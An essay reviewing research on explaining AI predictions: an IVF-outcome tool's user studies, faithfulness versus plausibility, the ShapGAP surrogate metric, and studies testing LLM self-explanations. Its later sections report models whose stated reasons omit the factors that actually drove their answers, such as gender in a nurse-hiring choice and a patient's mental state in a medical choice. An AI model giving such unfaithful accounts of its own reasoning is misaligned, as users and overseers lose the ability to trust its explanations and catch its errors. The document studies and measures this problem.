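The sample of 11 people is far too small to establish that these patterns hold more widely. If they did, they would be a problem for intrinsic evaluation, because users would trust a tool according to how well they felt they understood it, even when they had misread it. In a sample this size, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.4 would occur by chance about one time in five. The link with trust is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes from the same 11 people. The gap between 0.86 and 0.76 is also weak evidence of overconfidence, because one figure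 averages answers of "yes", "partially" and "no" while the other counts correct answers. About three more correct answers across the whole group would have nearly closed the gap.

Four of the participants also gave interviews, and all four talked about the emotional or financial side of treatment. In a survey or interview response, one participant described how upsetting the figures can be for people on "the wrong side of the statistics". This person had been through seven embryo transfers while hearing of success rates like 83%. Such distress might affect how a tool should present the number, though clearer wording about probabilities would not remove it.

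In *Understanding what users want from NLG*, Reiter (2025) acknowledges that his group's studies of user needs have been small, with 50 participants or fewer. One reason is that he insists on domain experts or people who care about the application, and excludes crowdworkers and "random students". That trade-off is reasonable for this kind of question, because a few comments from real patients are enough to show that people ask about missing features, though not how common the question is among the website's users.

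### Do users care how the model reasons?

Reiter concluded from the IVF study that end users in general may be less interested in a model's reasoning than in what information it takes into account. As a user, he would want to know whether a model had properly accounted for his unusual circumstances and whether the model was out of date. His example is a refused credit card application, where he would want to know what information the lender's model had ignored.

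The survey only partly supports this. No participant explicitly questioned the model's reasoning in the open comments, but when the researchers offered a list of questions, six of the 11 chose one about reasoning. Eight chose questions about the model's performance or data. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that lay users may struggle to put such concerns into technical terms. The list may also have exaggerated their interest, since participants could tick as many questions as they liked. Still, one survey or interview respondent suggested a visual way of highlighting the reasons behind a prediction, which is effectively a request for reasoning.

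Questions about missing features are also harder to separate from questions about reasoning than Reiter implies. A woman who asks why the tool ignored her endometriosis is partly asking how it arrived at her result. The study supports adding information about the model's scope to explanations, but it gives much less support for leaving out the model's reasoning.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) also found that people ask about more than a standard explanation covers. Participants could question a conversational system about an explanation on the screen, and 77.5% of their queries went beyond what that explanation could support. When the explanation showed which features mattered for one prediction, these queries were most often about what action to take. But in the version of the system that could offer further explanations, about 65% of the out-of-scope queries led to one, and most of the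 rest were about terminology or broader aspects of the model. Existing XAI methods could therefore still provide much of what people wanted, which fits the six out of 11 better than it fits a general lack of interest in reasoning.

### The planned dialogue system

Because patients' questions vary so much, the team proposed a dialogue system to answer them. Reiter described it in 2025 as work in progress based on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. The documents would include the reasons for leaving features out, which is sensible because those reasons are available only if someone writes them down. All four interviewees were familiar with chatbots, but only two responded positively to the idea. One had been frustrated by chatbots that failed to personalise their answers, and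 wanted the system to understand the acronyms that IVF patients use.

Reiter expected an evaluation later in 2025, but no results seem to have appeared. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language technology, lists none on its *Adarsa Sivaprasad* page, which includes papers up to June 2026. The page does list a 2026 paper that Sivaprasad wrote with Barkavi Sundararajan and David Howcroft about how RAG systems fail. The failures include answers that depart from the retrieved documents and retrieval that varies between attempts. Either failure could give a patient the wrong reason for a missing feature.

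People can also mistake a chatbot for the model it is explaining. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), a decision tree made the predictions and a language model handled the conversation, but one participant said the predictions came from the language model. Someone who makes this mistake about OPIS might judge its predictions by how fluently a chatbot writes, although they come from a regression fitted to data from over 100,000 patients.

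### Testing explanations in real use

In *Future of NLG evaluation*, written after the RetroEval symposium in June 2026, Reiter called for more rigorous experiments, less reliance on benchmarks, and more impact, qualitative and safety evaluation. His argument is about NLG in general, but each kind of evaluation could be applied to a system like OPIS.

Impact evaluation measures how a deployed system changes something its users or owners care about. Fertility clinics could give explanations to a randomly chosen half of their patients, then compare how realistic the two groups' expectations were and how satisfied they later felt with their treatment decisions. A case study by Daniel Braun in the symposium proceedings shows why such tests are worthwhile. Braun evaluated software that helped staff answer customers' emails, which did well in standard performance tests, but staff took no less time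 per email after it was introduced.

Tests with real users can also give different results from simulations. Reiter cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which language models handled health queries well when given a scenario directly or when talking to a simulated user, but did much worse with human users, who often communicated in a confused way. These users were only pretending to be ill, and Reiter notes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (2026) that real patients care more about the information and probably bring their own knowledge and preconceptions. By that standard, the four years of OPIS comments are better evidence of what patients want than the survey about Anna.

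In qualitative evaluation, researchers look closely at a small number of comments, interviews or errors. Reiter (2024), in *Qualitative evaluation*, describes a Babytalk system called BT45 that helped clinicians less than the team had hoped. When the researchers examined the cases where it did poorly, they found problems with the narrative, such as a weak overview of long-term trends. They could not have learned what to fix from an average score. For explanations, researchers could examine cases where users accepted a wrong prediction and ask those users what they had understood.

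Safety evaluation looks for the worst cases, including rare ones. Reiter considers a medical language model unacceptable if it gives harmful output even 0.1% of the time. A test of 100 randomly chosen explanations would miss a fault that rare about 90% of the time, so the user studies so far could easily have missed such a fault. An IVF tool could fail seriously by assuring a woman that her condition makes no difference when the developers had no data on it, leading her to pay for another cycle. Researchers would have to search for such failures by trying unusual combinations of conditions, and keep monitoring the explanations once patients were using them.

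## Can an explanation be convincing and still misdescribe the model?

In his 2019 paper, Reiter describes an example patient, John, who is 67, has smoked a pack a day for 50 years and has no family history of lung cancer. An online calculator gave John a 6% chance of developing lung cancer within six years. Reiter explains this result in two ways. The first lists John's details in short sentences and ends with the 6%. The second is a single sentence saying that John has smoked for 50 years, "so" he may develop lung cancer "even though" he has no family history of it.

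Reiter considers the list more accurate but thinks people will probably understand the sentence better, and he accepts the loss of accuracy. The calculator combines all its inputs at once, without sorting them into good and bad news, whereas the sentence picks out two facts and contrasts them.

His reason, for which he cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is that people follow linked reasons more easily than a list of numbers and probabilities. Kahneman also pointed out that doctors had been reluctant to use statistical models for diagnosis, even when the models worked well. Reiter thinks this is because doctors are not comfortable with reasoning that combines many features. He adds that the problem is putting such reasoning into words. He can easily recognise his son, which also means combining many features, but he finds it very hard to describe him well enough for someone else to pick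 him out.

The list also doesn't show whether John's smoking, age or education contributed most to the 6%, even though every sentence in it is true. Reiter doesn't mention this weakness.

In the shorter version, "so" and "even though" are claims about the calculation, and they may be false. Researchers use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation seems to a person and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects what led the model to its output. Reiter's argument is a good one for plausibility. But he also wants explanations to help users catch a model's mistakes, and an unfaithful explanation can hide them.

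### A sentence that sounds right

Suppose a much simpler model calculates John's risk. It starts at 0.5%, adds 0.1 percentage points for each year of smoking a pack a day, and adds 0.5 points for anyone over 65. It also takes family history as an input but gives it a weight of zero, perhaps because few people in the training data knew theirs. John's risk is 0.5 + 5 + 0.5, which is again 6%.

Reiter's sentence would sound just as good for this model. The "so" is correct, because without the smoking, John's risk would be only 1%. But "even though" implies that his lack of family history lowered his predicted risk. Changing the family history answer to "yes" and running the model again still gives 6%, so the explanation is wrong.

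Asking readers whether the sentence makes sense would not reveal the error, because a family history does raise the risk of lung cancer. The sentence agrees with what many readers already know, and a doctor might find it especially convincing. Readers' sense of having understood is a poor guide to whether the explanation is accurate, and in the small IVF study it was not associated with better answers about the graph.

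The error could matter to John. If his sister has just been diagnosed with lung cancer, his doctor might update the form, see the same 6%, and conclude that her illness doesn't affect his risk. A doctor who knew that the model ignores family history would treat 6% as too low.

In this case an explanation can be both readable and faithful. "Smoking accounts for 5 of John's 6 percentage points, and the calculator ignores family history" is about as easy to read as Reiter's version. A program could also keep "even though" but use it only when changing the fact would raise the prediction. It would have to test this with John's own details, because in a more complex model family history might matter for non-smokers but not for him. The programs for decision trees and Bayesian networks already take their links from the model, although the factor arguments only approximate the network's probabilities.

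More elaborate stories give a writer more chances to add something that is not in the model. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) shows one credit decision as both a list and a narrative. The €3,632 loan request pushes the prediction towards bad credit risk, the applicant's age of 22 pushes it almost as far towards good, and three smaller factors make the final prediction good. The narrative turns these factors into a sequence, in which the model "starts by looking at" the amount and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back.

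The narrative gets the direction and relative size of each factor right. However, the scores behind it have no order in time, so the story of an initial worry that gradually fades doesn't come from them. That story probably does little harm here, but one of the metrics Cedro and Martens propose for narrative quality measures how much less predictable a text becomes when its sentences are shuffled. This metric would tend to give higher scores to texts with a strong sequence, whether or not the model has one.

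### Checking the facts

The simplest check is whether the text matches the input data. Thomson and Reiter developed a method for this in 2020, using computer-written reports of basketball games, and Reiter described it in his 2022 talk. Three vetted crowdworkers mark the mistakes in each report and label each one as a wrong name, number or word, misleading context, something they cannot check, or another kind of error. A researcher then combines their answers by majority vote.

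In one report, the program wrote that the Memphis Grizzlies had a strong first half and outscored the Phoenix Suns 59-42. According to the game data, the Suns led 52-46 at half-time, so the reported score is wrong and "strong" is hard to defend.

The annotators largely agreed with each other, but the method cost about $30 per 300-word report. Kasner and colleagues later trained a language model to find the errors. It caught 78% of the wrong numbers and 51% of the wrong words, but none of the context errors.

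Annotators using this method would find nothing wrong with the explanation of John's risk if they had only his medical record, because he has smoked for 50 years and has no family history. To catch the mistake, they would also need to know how the model uses each fact.

### Surrogate models and ShapGAP

When a model is too complex to explain directly, or outsiders have no access to it, researchers sometimes fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates it. They can then explain the surrogate instead. They usually test a surrogate by measuring how often it makes the same prediction as the original.

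In *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023) argue that this test is too weak, because two models can agree on a prediction for completely different reasons. Their work was part of NL4XAI, but Reiter did not co-write the paper.

Their metric, ShapGAP, uses SHAP scores to compare the reasons behind the models' predictions. SHAP starts from a baseline prediction and divides the difference between it and the actual prediction among the inputs. Each input's score is its average effect when added to every possible combination of the others. An input that never changes the prediction gets a score of zero.

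Here is how two models might both reach 6% for John from a baseline of 1%:

| | Smoking | Age | Family history | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | +4 | +1 | 0 | 6% |
| Surrogate | +1 | +4 | 0 | 6% |

This could happen if most long-term smokers in the data were also old, so the surrogate could use age in place of smoking. The predictions match for John, but an explanation based on the surrogate would wrongly give his age as the main problem. The surrogate would also probably overestimate the risk for a 67-year-old man who had never smoked.

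ShapGAP measures the distance between the two rows of scores and averages it over many cases. Mariotti (2023) describes two versions in *Navigating the Landscape of Explainable AI*. The Euclidean version measures straight-line distance, which is about 4.2 for John. The cosine version compares the direction of the scores and ranges from 0 to 2, according to *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection* (2024), which used ShapGAP to study how privacy protections change explanations. John's cosine distance is about 0.53. If another surrogate gave scores of +2 and +0.5, the cosine distance would be zero, because the balance between smoking and age is the same as in the original. The Euclidean distance would still be about 2.1, because the surrogate gives both factors only half their effect.

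Mariotti and colleagues compared ShapGAP with the usual test on real healthcare and finance datasets. They found that a surrogate could be highly accurate at the task and still give unfaithful explanations. *Surrogate Fidelity* reports a similar problem with LLMs. Researchers often study an open model when they cannot look inside a closed one, but across eleven models, matching predictions substantially overstated how similarly the models behaved.

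ShapGAP is only as reliable as the SHAP scores it compares. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for some models even exactly computed scores misrepresent which features matter more. Calculating the scores also normally means running the original model on many altered inputs, so a company that keeps its model secret would have to do the check itself. And because ShapGAP compares two models and doesn't check the text, a program could still describe a good surrogate badly.

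### Language models that explain themselves

An LLM can write an explanation of its own answer, with no surrogate or separate program. But the reason it gives can be convincing without having affected the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) treats this as one of the main problems with self-explanations. According to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), a 2023 study found that people were very convinced by self-explanations, but how convinced they were did not correlate with how well the explanations let them predict the model's behaviour.

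In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations often mentioned skills, personality and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

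This is the same kind of test as changing John's family history. John's explanation includes a fact that had no effect, and the nursing explanations leave out one that had a large effect. Checking either explanation against the input data would not reveal the problem.

Matton and colleagues turned this test into a score. They used GPT-4o to change or remove one concept in a question at a time, such as the candidates' ages, and measured how much the model's answers shifted. They also counted how often the model's explanations implied that the concept mattered. The score is the correlation between these two measures, so it is close to 1 if explanations mostly mention the concepts that affect the answer, and negative if they mostly mention the ones that don't. The brackets give 90% credible intervals:

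| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The explanations were partly faithful. In one medical question, a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's choice of treatment most, but its explanations never mentioned this. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had much smaller effects.

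Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The two GPT models nearly always declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was still ambiguous, but both models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered their safety training. Declining was the better answer, but the models' explanation was incomplete.

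The scores are less certain than the individual cases. Each column is based on 30 questions and the intervals overlap widely, so the study does not show that GPT-3.5 was the most faithful. Other researchers had designed the social bias task to provoke unfaithful explanations, and all three models are now old.

### Asking what would change the answer

A user can also ask an LLM what would have changed its answer. An LLM that predicts a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease might say it would have predicted low risk at 110. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such claims from seven models were true. They used simplified datasets on income, house prices and heart disease, each with fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could collect a model's prediction for every case and find the smallest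 change that reversed it.

When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such an explanation is true, but it tells the user almost nothing about where the model's prediction changes.

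When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one too small to reverse the prediction. On the income data, the average share of proposals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the models and datasets, only 15% of the answers were exactly right. Randomness explains little of this. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed proposals failed every time.

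Mayne describes how this could affect a patient in a blog post with the same title. A clinician might prescribe drugs to lower a man's blood pressure slightly because the model's output indicated that this would be enough to change its prediction, when it would not. Mayne suggests that training rewards models for learning about the world but does little to reward them for learning about their own behaviour. The program for decision trees avoids this problem because it searches the tree for the answer.

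A simple test can catch the false claims. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had models generate several possible changes and tested whether each one reversed the prediction. In their experiments, this was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. Testing confirms that a change works, but not that it is the smallest one that does.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the most positive evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They wanted a new test because an older one no longer revealed much. As they explain in a blog post, researchers used to add a hint to a question, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and see whether a model followed the hint without mentioning it, but newer models mostly ignore such hints.

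The new test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, one model predicts whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Another model, the observer, then predicts the first model's answer for a real patient who differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%.

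The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. They used five models, some of them among the 18, as observers. Explanations helped for every model tested, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped most on diabetes (43% on average) and least on moral dilemmas (6%).

These results do not contradict the 2025 study on blood pressure and house prices. An explanation that correctly names age as important can help an observer guess the answer for a much younger patient, even if the model cannot identify the age at which its prediction would change.

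But a high score doesn't require much self-knowledge. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the other families. A model with no access to the original's reasoning could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference was consistent across all five families, so self-explanations do seem to contain some extra information, but most of their value here seems to come from giving sensible reasons for models that usually behave sensibly.

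Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation was that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

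Hidden prejudice was not the main issue in such cases. When predicting income, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. The observers were all AI models, so the study does not show how much the explanations would help a patient or doctor, who might be more easily persuaded by a reasonable-sounding principle.
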